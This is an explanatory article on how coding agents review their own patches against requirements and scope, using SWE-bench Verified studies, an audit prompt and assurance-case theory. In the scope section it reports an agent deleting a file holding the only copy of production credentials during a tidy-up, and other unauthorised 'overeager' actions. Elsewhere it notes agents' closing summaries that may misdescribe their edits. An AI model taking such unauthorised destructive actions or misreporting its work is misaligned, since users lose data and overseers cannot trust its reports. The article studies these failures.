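# Adversarial self-checking of AI-generated code changes against requirements and scope

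## What is a self-check of a code change?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks. It reads existing code, edits files, runs commands and returns the changed code. Before returning the code, it can review its own work, as software developers review one another's changes before adding them to a shared project. In an adversarial self-check, the model that wrote the change looks for a concrete reason the change fails.

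### How an agent makes a change

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. It responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. The surrounding program, called the harness, executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes its final message. That message is separate from the edited files, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it describes them correctly.

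An agent already does some checking as it works. Anthropic's guide to a similar agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent that fixes a failing test, for example, will normally run the test again. A self-check adds a deliberate review of the finished change.

What the reviewer examines is a patch (or diff): the set of lines that a change adds, deletes or alters, compared with the version before it. Django, a Python framework for building websites, supplies a small example. Its username validators accepted names that ended in a line break. The developers' fix, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, makes the same replacement in each of two validators:

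```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. In Python's regular expressions, `$` matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the end of the text.

A requirement is a statement, made before anyone judges the change, of what the result must or must not do. Here, the validators must reject a username that ends in a line break. A test is a short program that checks a requirement by running the code. For this requirement, it gives the validator "alice" followed by a line break and reports a failure if the validator accepts it. A test covers only the inputs its author chose. A self-check divides the change into claims, which are single checkable statements such as "the validator still accepts 'alice'". It relies on accepted premises, such as the task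 text, without proving them again.

### Three separate questions

When an agent writes a patch for the Django issue, the obvious question is whether the patch does what the issue requires. A patch that repairs only one of the two validators does not meet the requirements.

A separate question is whether the patch does *only* what the issue requires. The agent might also narrow the set of permitted characters. The line-break test would still pass, but the site would reject valid usernames. This is a question of edit scope, which is the content the task permits the agent to alter. Edit scope applies to documents too. If an editor asks for corrected dates in a chapter, rewriting a sentence next to a date is outside the edit scope, however good the new sentence is. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) points out that the length of a patch is a poor guide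 to whether it stays in scope, because a count of changed lines cannot separate necessary edits from unnecessary ones.

The remaining question is whether the agent stayed within its action scope, the set of actions that the task permits, while making the change. An agent can exceed this scope without leaving a trace in the patch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casual request to tidy a directory with five files: two project files, two pieces of trash and an old file that holds the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. In one of the paper's runs, an agent deleted all five files. This completed the task, since the trash was gone, but it also destroyed the credentials.

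The researchers formally define an action as overeager if it meets two conditions. First, the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly. Second, it either changes the environment (files, running processes, network connections) or reads from a location that the researchers listed in advance as sensitive. An agent that considers deleting a file but doesn't do it therefore fails to meet the second condition.

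Authority in this sense is narrower than technical permission. Claude Code has a mode that asks the user before each file edit and shell command, and another that lets the agent edit and move files without asking. A user who picks the second mode for convenience has not approved every edit it allows. *SNARE* (2026), a later study of the same behaviour, adds that an agent can exceed its authority at any intermediate step while the task still counts as complete, so a benchmark that scores only completion counts a run that did damage as a success. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can restore edited files from snapshots but cannot undo actions on remote databases or deployments, so a review of the finished patch comes too late for those actions.

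### The two errors of a check

Every check ends in a verdict. Measuring the check's accuracy requires an oracle, which is a separate way to decide whether a verdict is correct, such as a hidden test suite or an expert's judgement. Measured against the oracle, a check can make a false acceptance, which passes a wrong change, or a false rejection, which fails a correct one. The table shows a hypothetical check that judges 100 patches.

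| | Oracle: correct (70) | Oracle: wrong (30) |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes the change (75)** | 65 correct acceptances | 10 false acceptances |
| **Check fails the change (25)** | 5 false rejections | 20 correct rejections |

Neither error rate means much alone, because a reviewer can avoid every false rejection by passing all changes, or every false acceptance by failing them all. The two errors also have different consequences. A false acceptance lets a fault into the product, while a false rejection wastes a developer's time or leads the agent to rewrite code that worked.

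Many studies report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of the items a check picks out that it was right to pick out, and recall is the share of the items it should have picked out that it did. Studies differ in which items they count, so the same check can have different precision and recall in different studies. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts accepted patches, so its precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct. In the table that is 65 of 75, or 87%, and the matching recall is 65 of 70, or 93%. A study that treated the same check as a detector of defective patches would count rejected patches instead, giving a precision of 20 of 25, or 80%, and a recall of 20 of 30, or 67%.

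Goel and colleagues count a smaller unit, the individual edit within a patch. Their precision for an audit is the share of edits flagged as unneeded that were in fact unneeded. They also use the term "necessity precision" for the share of a patch's parts that the tests need, which is a property of the patch and involves no reviewer. A precision or recall figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what it is a share of. The meaning of "false positive" also varies. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) asks models to compare code with a written requirement without running it, and uses the phrase for buggy code that the model accepts. In a study of reported defects, it would mean a false alarm about correct code.

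### What the reviewer shares with the author

Reviewers differ in how much of the author's information, reasoning and training they share. This difference matters because a reviewer who relies on the same thing as the author can make the same mistake.

Self-review in the same session shares nearly all its context with the work under review. Bolin explains that the harness includes a conversation's earlier messages and tool calls in the prompt for each new turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's closing message. When the model reviews its patch, the prompt therefore contains its own diagnosis and its claim of success. In a long session, the diagnosis may even be better preserved than the task, because the harness condenses the history, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions can get lost. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of how models rate their own actions,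 also distinguishes review in the turn that produced the work from review in a later turn of the same conversation.

In a fresh-session review, the same model checks the change without the earlier conversation history. The usual method, described in UT Austin's lecture slides *Orchestration patterns*, is to save the diff to a file, open a new conversation, and give the model the file with a request for findings. According to the slides, the new session is no more capable than the old one and is useful only because it is independent. How much earlier context it carries over depends on the settings. Claude Code loads project instructions and notes saved from earlier work at the start of a session, and a subagent (a helper with its own conversation) begins with a copy of the existing history if the user starts it as a "fork".

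A second model also has different training. UT Austin's *Cross-model verification* argues that models of one family may share blind spots, which a re-check by the same family would repeat. Both models still read the same task text, so an ambiguous sentence can mislead both.

Running the code is a different kind of check, because the author's reasoning does not influence how a computer executes a test. However, Mohsin and colleagues warn that when an agent writes a test for its own patch, both can rest on the same misreading of the issue, so the test will pass even though the patch is wrong.

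A person who did not write the change has the least in common with the model and may know project conventions that no test checks. All of these except self-review in the same session could arguably be called independent review, but the term is incomplete unless one says what the reviewer is independent of: the conversation, the model, or the interpretation of the task.

### SWE-bench Verified, the common test bed

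Several studies of these reviewers take their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each problem comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's files) and must produce a patch. It never sees the tests that serve as the oracle. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is in place. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, and show whether a patch has broken something else. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes both sets. Goel and colleagues note that the grading procedure also resets the test files, so tests that an agent adds or edits do not affect its score.

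The benchmark is a filtered version of an older one, SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of the original problems, assigning three developers to each, and discarded 68.3%, largely because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject valid solutions. The remaining problems are mostly small, so results on them provide little evidence about checks of large changes. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, the developers judged that 39% of these problems would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour.

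By 2026 the oracle had turned out to be less reliable than the screening suggested. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and reported material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required particular implementation details. For example, the tests for one problem from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a valid solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, they cover three faults while the description covers one. The 59.4% does not carry over to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not solve consistently. But the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are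 all sound, which is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% in *SWE-bench Verified*.

The tests also accept patches they should reject. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the tests, distinguishes coverage gaps, where no test runs the changed code, from semantic blind spots, where a test runs the code but checks its behaviour too loosely to detect the fault. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traces part of the problem to the grading procedure, which runs only the test files that the developers' fix modified.

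A code change can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. That adjustment is large, because they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. The rejection rate may not hold for current agents, because the newest model in the study dates from 2025 and the agents could not respond to comments. Still, the result shows that two reasonable oracles, here the tests and the maintainers, can disagree about many patches.

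These faults affect measurements of self-review because a study counts the oracle's errors as the reviewer's. If the hidden tests reject a correct patch that the reviewer passes, the study counts a false acceptance. It counts a false rejection when the reviewer catches a fault that the tests miss. These errors usually distort a comparison of two reviewers on the same patches less than they distort an absolute error rate, since both reviewers are scored against the same wrong verdicts.

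Contamination is harder to allow for. Models learn from public code, and the benchmark's problems and solutions are public. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the issue for at least some problems. For the Django patch above, which is one of those problems, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the issue and the fix when given only the problem's identifier. A model that remembers a fix could recognise a correct patch without checking it. Researchers who run the benchmark can stop a model from looking up the answer, as Epoch AI does by cutting off network access and deleting the part of the project's history that contains the human fix, but they cannot remove what the model has already learned. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended a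 successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it has since investigated in a similar way.

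## How is each claim about a change attacked?

An agent has to judge its patch from the task text, the code and whatever it can run, and a general question such as "is this patch correct?" gives it little to look for. Checking one claim at a time makes the job more definite, because the reviewer can say in advance what would prove each claim wrong. The procedure has six steps, each of which appears in some form in at least one of the published methods described below:

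1. Restate the requirement without looking at the patch.
2. List the claims that the patch must satisfy.
3. Name the accepted premises for each claim.
4. Look for a counterexample to each claim.
5. Mark each claim as supported, refuted or unsupported.
6. Revise the patch, or report what remains open.

### The procedure on a small patch

Suppose a shop's software has a discount function in a file called `pricing.py`. The function accepts any percentage from 0 up to but not including 100. An issue asks for it to accept 0 to 100 inclusive, and adds that only `pricing.py` should change. An agent returns this patch:

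```
pricing.py
-    if not 0 <= percent < 100:
+    if not 0 < percent <= 100:
         raise ValueError("invalid discount")

format.py
-def money(amount):
+def format_money(amount):
```

The function raises an error when the percentage is out of range. The agent moved the equals sign from the lower bound to the upper bound, so the function now accepts 100 but rejects 0. It should accept both. The agent also renamed a small helper function that other code can call, in a file outside the edit scope.

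Before reading the patch, a reviewer writes down the requirements using only the issue. The function must accept every value from 0 to 100 inclusive and still reject everything else, and only `pricing.py` may change. A reviewer who reads the patch first sees that the upper bound now includes 100, the value the issue seems to be about, and may restate the requirement as "accept 100", a weaker requirement that the patch satisfies.

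Most of the claims come from the restated requirement, because omissions are easy to miss in a diff. The diff can add other claims. Whoever wrote the issue had no reason to mention callers of `money`, but the rename could break them, so the list also includes "no caller breaks". The table shows four of the claims.

| Claim | Accepted premises | Search for a counterexample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
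| "100 is accepted" | The issue and the new condition | `0 < 100 <= 100` is true, so the function raises no error | Supported |
| "0 is accepted" | The issue and the new condition | `0 < 0` is false, so the function raises an error | Refuted |
| "No caller breaks" | The diff, which renames `money` | Code that still calls `money` would fail, but nobody has searched for any | Unsupported |
| "Only pricing.py changed" | The issue and the diff | The diff also alters `format.py` | Refuted |

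A claim is "supported" when the premises cover it and a real search for a counterexample has failed. The claim about 100 concerns a single value, so substituting that value is enough to check it. A claim about every value between 0 and 100 would need an argument about the comparison itself, because testing 50 doesn't show what happens at 99.5.

"Unsupported" means that the reviewer has neither a counterexample nor enough evidence to rule one out. Searching the project for `money` will change the verdict on callers. Finding a call that still uses the old name would refute the claim, while finding none would support it. However, a text search can miss calls where the program assembles the function's name while running, and it doesn't cover other projects that use the helper.

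The agent can now revise the patch by changing the condition to `0 <= percent <= 100` and restoring the helper's old name, which removes the concern about callers. Because the patch has changed, the earlier verdict on 100 no longer counts, and the agent has to check that claim again. Some claims will stay open because the agent lacks access to the code or the person that could settle them. It should report these claims as unsupported and say what would settle them.

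### What a check may take for granted

The reviewer accepts the task text, the code as it stands and recorded results of running it as premises, but not the agent's own summary. For the discount patch, the agent's closing message might read "Discounts from 0 to 100 inclusive now work, and nothing else has changed." That sentence repeats the claims under review, so a reviewer who relies on it will find them all supported, whatever the patch contains.

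A recorded run is an accepted premise, but it only establishes what the code does, not what it should do. If a reviewer has derived from the issue that the function must accept 0, a run that ends in an error for 0 refutes the claim that the patch meets this requirement. But if the reviewer starts from the run and writes a test that expects the error, the faulty patch passes.

Names and comments are also weak evidence, since they record what a programmer intended. In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) tell their code-checking agent not to treat a rule as satisfied just because the code contains a suggestive name or comment. Similarly, if a requirement prohibits something, the agent may not report a violation just because related code exists. It has to look for a path by which the program could do the prohibited thing.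 A check that required evidence only for favourable verdicts would raise many false alarms.

The procedure also works on prose. Suppose a report cites a survey in which 28 of 40 clinics said that waiting times fell after they adopted a booking system. It says "Most of the clinics surveyed reported shorter waits after adopting the system", and an editor asks for a shorter sentence. The agent writes "The system shortens waiting times at clinics." The new sentence is shorter, but it must also assert no more than its source.

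A counterexample to that claim is a situation in which the source is true and the edited sentence is false. Perhaps the clinics hired more receptionists in the same year, and the extra staff cut the waits. The survey would still be accurate but the edited sentence would be wrong, so the edit has turned a report from some clinics into a statement about what the system causes. The agent's note that it "tightened the wording without changing the meaning" is a summary, so it can't be used as a premise to defend the edit. "Most surveyed clinics reported shorter waits with the system" would meet both requirements.

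### A published audit prompt

Mohsin and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind and sent it to an agent after the agent submitted a patch. The prompt tells the agent to assume that the patch is wrong and to act as a hostile reviewer whose only job is to find a concrete reason it fails. The agent may conclude that the patch is fine only after it has seriously tried to break it in several ways. The researchers allowed up to three audits per attempt, but most audits changed no code.

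Before its numbered steps, the prompt warns the model never to take the expected answer from the current code's output. It calls this the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review, but gives no figures. The steps are as follows.

**Ground truth.** The model restates the issue with exact inputs, expected outputs and when each applies. For the scenario that failed, it derives the correct result from the issue text before looking again at what the patch produces. An agent auditing the discount patch would write down that 0 is valid. The model also lists the functions that the requirement involves, and if the patch touches none of them, it should assume that it edited the wrong place. Because the model wrote the patch earlier in the same conversation, the prompt controls only the order in which it writes things down, not whether it has seen the patch.

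**Root cause.** The model checks whether each edit removes the fault or hides a symptom. It must reject three kinds of symptom fix named in the prompt: ignoring an error, forcing a value into range, and writing a special case for the exact input in the issue. For example, a patch that silently changed a 100% discount to 99.99% would make the error disappear but still charge the customer. The model must also confirm that inputs the old code handled correctly still work. This check alone should expose the fault in the discount patch, because the old function accepted 0.

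**Adversarial tests.** The model writes a temporary script that compares the code's result with the one the model derived from the issue. It also runs the project's existing tests for every file it changed, then deletes its scripts to keep them out of the diff. The step begins by telling the model to run the issue's fail-to-pass tests, which is odd because SWE-bench normally hides those tests, and Mohsin and colleagues state that the audit received no feedback from the grader.

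The prompt lists edge cases that often cause trouble, including missing values, zero, values at and just past a boundary, unexpected types, duplicates and repeated calls to the same function. The model must decide the correct behaviour for each from the requirement. It can do this for 0 and 100 in the discount example, but the issue does not mention a missing percentage. If the model has to decide every case anyway, it may invent a requirement and reject correct code.

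**Regressions and completeness.** The model confirms that it has not weakened, renamed or deleted a test, and removes debugging output and unrelated rewriting, such as the renamed helper in the discount patch. Under the prompt, a diff that changes only whitespace, comments or the order of imports also counts as a failure, because it cannot change what the program does.

If any step turns up a problem, the model fixes it and starts again from the first step. It may submit only when every step passes. The published prompt therefore makes no provision for unsupported claims. If the model cannot find out whether code outside the project calls `money`, it can keep auditing or treat the question as settled, but the prompt gives it no way to hand the question to the user. The prompt also barely covers action scope. It tells the model to delete temporary scripts, but not to check whether the user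 authorised the commands it ran.

### Three ways to defeat an argument

A counterexample attacks a claim directly. Engineers who work on safety use a wider set of attacks when they review an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property such as being safe to operate. Standards for cars, railways and other critical systems can require one. In 2013, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed judging an assurance case by the reasons for doubt that it removes. They call a reason for doubt a defeater, and hold that there are only three types:

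- A **rebutting** defeater denies the conclusion by giving a counterexample.
- An **undermining** defeater denies the evidence.
- An **undercutting** defeater denies the step between them: the evidence may be sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it in these circumstances.

Their illustration is the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird." If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a bat, the evidence is false and the argument fails, even though the conclusion is true because bats can fly. If Tweety is a juvenile of a species that flies, the evidence is true but the conclusion is uncertain.

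Suppose the agent argues that the function in its discount patch accepts 0 because all the tests pass. A reviewer can rebut the conclusion by calling the function with 0 and recording the error. The reviewer can also undermine the evidence by showing that the tests ran before the agent's last edit. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case, in which "all tests pass" fails as evidence because the tested system is not the one in use. Or the reviewer can undercut the argument by pointing out that no test calls the function with 0.

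Of these attacks, only the call with 0 refutes the claim. The outdated test run and the missing test would leave it unsupported, but the function may still be correct. A reviewer who treats every gap in the evidence as a fault in the code will therefore reject good patches.

The theory also explains why a passing test can add so little. Goodenough and colleagues argue that a successful test is meaningful only because of the doubt it eliminates. For example, a test that applies a 50% discount passes both before and after the patch. It eliminates the doubt that the agent has broken the function completely, but no doubt about either end of the range. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the absence of doubt and says that evidence supports a claim only indirectly, by eliminating doubts about it.

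Confidence in this sense is written *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of doubts a reviewer has identified about a claim and *i* is the number eliminated. It isn't a fraction, and its inventors stress that it has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. In their example, the makers of a medical device claim that the markings on its keypad are unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities, and logs from user trials show no errors. The argument faces six specific doubts, such as whether the experts reviewed the current design and whether there were too few trials. The makers can eliminate four, but they have not shown that the users in the trials or the conditions of use were typical, so confidence is 4|6. The two remaining doubts, called residual doubt, are more informative than the count because they show what further evidence the makers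 need.

The count can misjudge a self-check because a model can score well by raising only weak objections. If it raises two and answers both, it reaches 2|2, which looks better than the 9|10 of a model that raises ten serious objections and answers nine. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts replaces the question of whether the evidence supports the claim with the question of whether the list is complete, which needs its own argument. In principle, there is always another doubt to add. Goodenough and colleagues stop when no further doubt seems credible, which leaves the decision to the reviewer's judgement.

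Leaving the attack on a claim to the wrong person is dangerous because people tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. Diemert and colleagues cite the 2006 crash in Afghanistan of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. A model checking a patch it has just declared finished could show a similar bias.

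One protection is a record of how the reviewer handled each doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method that treats a case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) asks for a written justification whenever someone includes or dismisses a defeater, so that others can audit the reasoning. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which presumably include doubts that an author raises because they are easy to answer. For a self-check, "I found no counterexample" is therefore an inadequate report. A useful report lists the inputs, callers and files the model examined and explains why each one failed to refute the claim.

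The strength of the evidence also limits how confident a reviewer can be in a verdict. In an example from Diemert and colleagues, a developer wants to show that a sorting routine has no defects. Code inspection and unit tests (tests of one small part of a program) together justify moderate confidence. High confidence would also need a formal proof, because neither inspection nor testing can show that defects are absent. These works argue for a method and illustrate it, but they do not measure whether reviewers who name defeaters find more faults than those who do not.

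### Does a required structure improve the reasoning?

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested a related idea at Meta. They gave an agent two patches for the same problem and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The agent could read the whole repository, including the tests, and run small scripts to see how Python behaves in general, but it could not run the project's code. Under the standard prompt, it reasoned freely and then answered yes or no. Under the alternative, which the researchers call semi-formal reasoning, it had to fill in a template.

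The template begins with a definition of equivalence. The agent then states, as premises, what each patch modifies and what the tests check. For each test, it claims that the test passes or fails under each patch and justifies the claim by tracing the path the program would take. If it concludes that the patches differ, it must name a test whose result differs between them. If it concludes that they are equivalent, it must explain why no such test exists. The argument is "semi-formal" because the agent writes it in ordinary language, so no program can verify it as it could verify a formal proof.

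One pair of patches shows what the template's structure can add. Both try to fix how Django prints the last two digits of a year before 1000. The first calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, while the second computes the remainder after division by 100. With free reasoning, the agent assumed from the name that `format` was Python's built-in function, worked out that both patches print "76" for the year 476, and declared them equivalent. With the template, it had to look up the definition. The file defines its own `format`, which takes precedence over the built-in one and expects a date, so the first patch fails with an error when it passes in the number 476.

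The researchers tested the template on several tasks with two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both columns of the table give the accuracy of an agent that could explore the code.

| Task | Model | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 170 difficult pairs of patches | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Compare 200 agent patches with the reference fix | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
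| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Answer 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Locate 90 bugs (all faulty regions within five guesses) | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% |

The researchers chose hard cases for the 170 pairs, including patches that look alike but differ in whether they resolve the issue. Accuracy rose by about ten points overall, but most of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where it rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On pairs that really differed, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%. These percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 different ones, so the template prevented 15 false alarms but caught only three more real differences. The main purpose of an adversarial self-check is to find differences that matter, and the template made the agent only slightly better at that.

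For the comparison with reference fixes, the researchers randomly drew 100 correct and 100 incorrect patches from another agent's output. A single call to Opus 4.5, with no exploration of the code, reached 86% accuracy. Letting the model explore freely added one point, and the template added another six. These figures are weak evidence of how accurately an agent would judge its own patch, because the verifier was judging another agent's work and could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests, which an agent reviewing its own work can't see.

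On the 170 pairs, the template improved accuracy but also raised the agent's average number of steps from 10 to about 28. The study did not test the agent reasoning freely for 28 steps, so some of the improvement may come from the extra steps rather than the template's structure. With the template, Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing on the code questions and lost about a point in locating bugs. Ugare and Chandra suggest that the benefit may level off where a model already does well. That could explain the result on the code questions but hardly the one on locating bugs, where Sonnet's accuracy was low.

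Ugare and Chandra's error analysis does not support their description of the completed template as a certificate that prevents the agent from skipping cases or making unsupported claims. The agent sometimes assumed what a function does without tracing it, despite being instructed to trace it. When it had no source code for an outside library, it guessed what the functions do from their names. In other cases it found a real difference between two patches and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

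A careful trace can even make a wrong answer more convincing. One question asked whether a program needs a particular check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a case where the directory could be missing, and concluded that the check was necessary. It had overlooked later code that already handles that case, and nothing in its answer showed the omission. The template makes an argument easier to inspect, but a reviewer still has to inspect it. In the patch comparisons, the researchers graded only the final answers, so their accuracy figures do not measure how often the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound.

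### When the requirement cannot be checked

All these methods depend on a requirement clear enough to test a change against. The word "inclusive" in the discount issue settles whether 100 is valid. If the issue had asked for discounts "up to 100 percent", two careful reviewers could have restated it differently, and tracing would not have shown which was right.

Zhou and colleagues designed their method to account for this problem and tried it on security software for a car's WiFi system at the Chinese manufacturer NIO. The method uses two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. The first, ruleMiner, reads the requirements sentence by sentence and extracts rules. It keeps a rule only if the text makes it mandatory and evidence could show that the software breaks it. Words such as "random" and "strong" do not become rules unless the text supplies something to measure. ruleMiner lists ambiguous,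 contradictory or incomplete statements separately as defects. The second agent, codeAuditor, then checks the source code against the remaining rules without running the code.

One password requirement called for uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but its example broke that rule. ruleMiner recorded the contradiction, which the company's staff had missed for more than a year. An agent that had to produce a rule from every sentence would have picked one reading and hidden the conflict.

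The separation is not always so clean. Another requirement was that the WiFi hotspot switch off when the system was "not in use", but that state was not defined. ruleMiner marked the requirement as low-confidence. codeAuditor still reported with high confidence that the code did not match it, because the code checked only for local inactivity and not the state of the whole system. Zhou and colleagues classify the result as a defect in the requirement, not a coding bug. In the terms of the discount example, the claim is unsupported, and a programmer who trusted a confident "refuted" would have tried to fix code that may have been right.

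The analysis reported 75 problems with the requirements across 222 items. Zhou and colleagues inspected the rules from the WiFi subset by hand and found none incorrect. The code audit produced eight findings marked "Fail" or "Unknown", and the researchers saw no false positives among those they inspected. One finding was a high-priority bug in mature code that had passed its earlier tests, and the developers fixed it.

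These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers did not measure recall, so the number of rules ruleMiner missed is unknown. They had reason to expect omissions, because repeated runs on the same text gave different rules even at the model's least random setting. To compensate, they merged the output of up to three runs. They do not say how many of the eight findings they inspected or how many were "Unknown". They attribute a few disputed cases to missing records of which code implements which requirement, not to the method. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that two agents did better than one agent given both the requirements and the code.

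A coding agent usually works from a short issue rather than a formal specification, but it can treat unclear sentences the same way. If the issue had said "up to 100 percent", the agent could implement the more likely reading, list "100 is accepted" as unsupported, and ask the user which reading they meant. The user can answer in a few seconds, and the next check can then rely on that answer instead of the agent's guess.

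## Does a model find its own errors when told to look for them?

Mohsin and colleagues tried their hostile audit prompt on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder-30B. During each audit, the agent could read the repository, run tests and revise its patch, but it got no feedback from the hidden tests.

### A costly audit with no gain

The audited agent resolved 184 issues, while the same model resolved 189 in a separate run with one attempt per issue and no audit. The table also shows two procedures that use the extra computation for new attempts instead of review.

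| Procedure | Issues resolved (of 500) | Agent steps | Steps per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 | 41,332 | 219 |
| One attempt and up to three audits | 184 | 189,371 | 1,029 |
| Independent retries | 221 | 130,564 | 591 |
| Eight samples | 234 | 275,943 | 1,179 |

A step is one interaction between the agent and its environment, whatever its length. The audited run took about 4.6 times as many steps as the single attempt but resolved no more issues. Independent retries took 31% fewer steps than the audited run and resolved 37 more issues. The comparison is rough because the procedures have different attempt limits and stopping rules. The paper calls self-verification the most expensive procedure, although its table shows that eight samples cost more.

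Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code, but only about 37% of the patches were correct. Even if the agent left every correct patch alone, at least 40% of all audits must have left a wrong patch unchanged, which is roughly two in three of the audits that examined a wrong patch.

When an audit led the agent to revise its patch, the agent rarely edited a different part of the code. Across the first patch and all revisions, it edited an average of 1.10 distinct locations per issue and tried 1.31 distinct edits. It was therefore unlikely to reach a fault in a file that the first patch had not touched.

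Resolving five fewer issues is too small a difference to show that auditing made the agent worse, and Mohsin and colleagues give no repeat runs or margins of error for this procedure. If the two runs disagreed on 45 issues, for example, a split of 25 to 20 would produce the gap, and 45 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Other figures in the paper imply that the same untrained model, again with one attempt per issue, resolved only about 164 of the 500 issues in another run (33.9% of 230 issues and 31.9% of the other 270). Changes in the set-up can evidently shift the count by far more than five.

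The experiment also covers only one fairly small model and one prompt. Its results are a good reason not to run this audit with this model, but a stronger model might do better with the same prompt.

### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether models can correct themselves. That year, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer over several rounds. Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, which also keeps a memory of written feedback from earlier attempts. Both groups reported clear gains.

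Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced many of the reported gains from self-correction to help that a real user could not supply. In some experiments, including one of Reflexion's, researchers used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This can't lower accuracy, because the model stops as soon as its answer is correct and revises only wrong answers.

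Huang and colleagues had models review and revise their own answers, with and without using the true answers to decide whether to keep each one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 began at 95.5% accuracy and rose to 97.5% with the true answers. When it had to decide for itself, it fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The difference was larger for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the true answers but fell to 38.1% after one round without them. On a multiple-choice question, a model that learns its choice was wrong has one fewer option to consider, so its next guess is more likely to be right even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

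GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the review request affected how much accuracy fell, but none of the three wordings Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4-Turbo improved it.

In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a sentence containing a set of given words, and self-correction raised the reported score from 44.0 to 67.0. But the first prompt explained the task poorly, and the feedback prompt explained it better. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without any review, and adding Self-Refine's loop lowered the score to 75.1. A fair test of an audit prompt for code should likewise give the unaudited agent the audit prompt's advice from the start, such as to derive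 the expected result from the issue. Otherwise, a gain could come from the advice rather than the review.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the conflicting experiments by the information available to the model. They classed Reflexion's test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, as unrealistic because its feedback came from comparing the model's response with the correct answer. They classed Self-Refine's tests as unfair because the first prompts were weak or incorrect. They accepted as fair Reflexion's coding experiments, which used a code interpreter, a tool real programmers also have.

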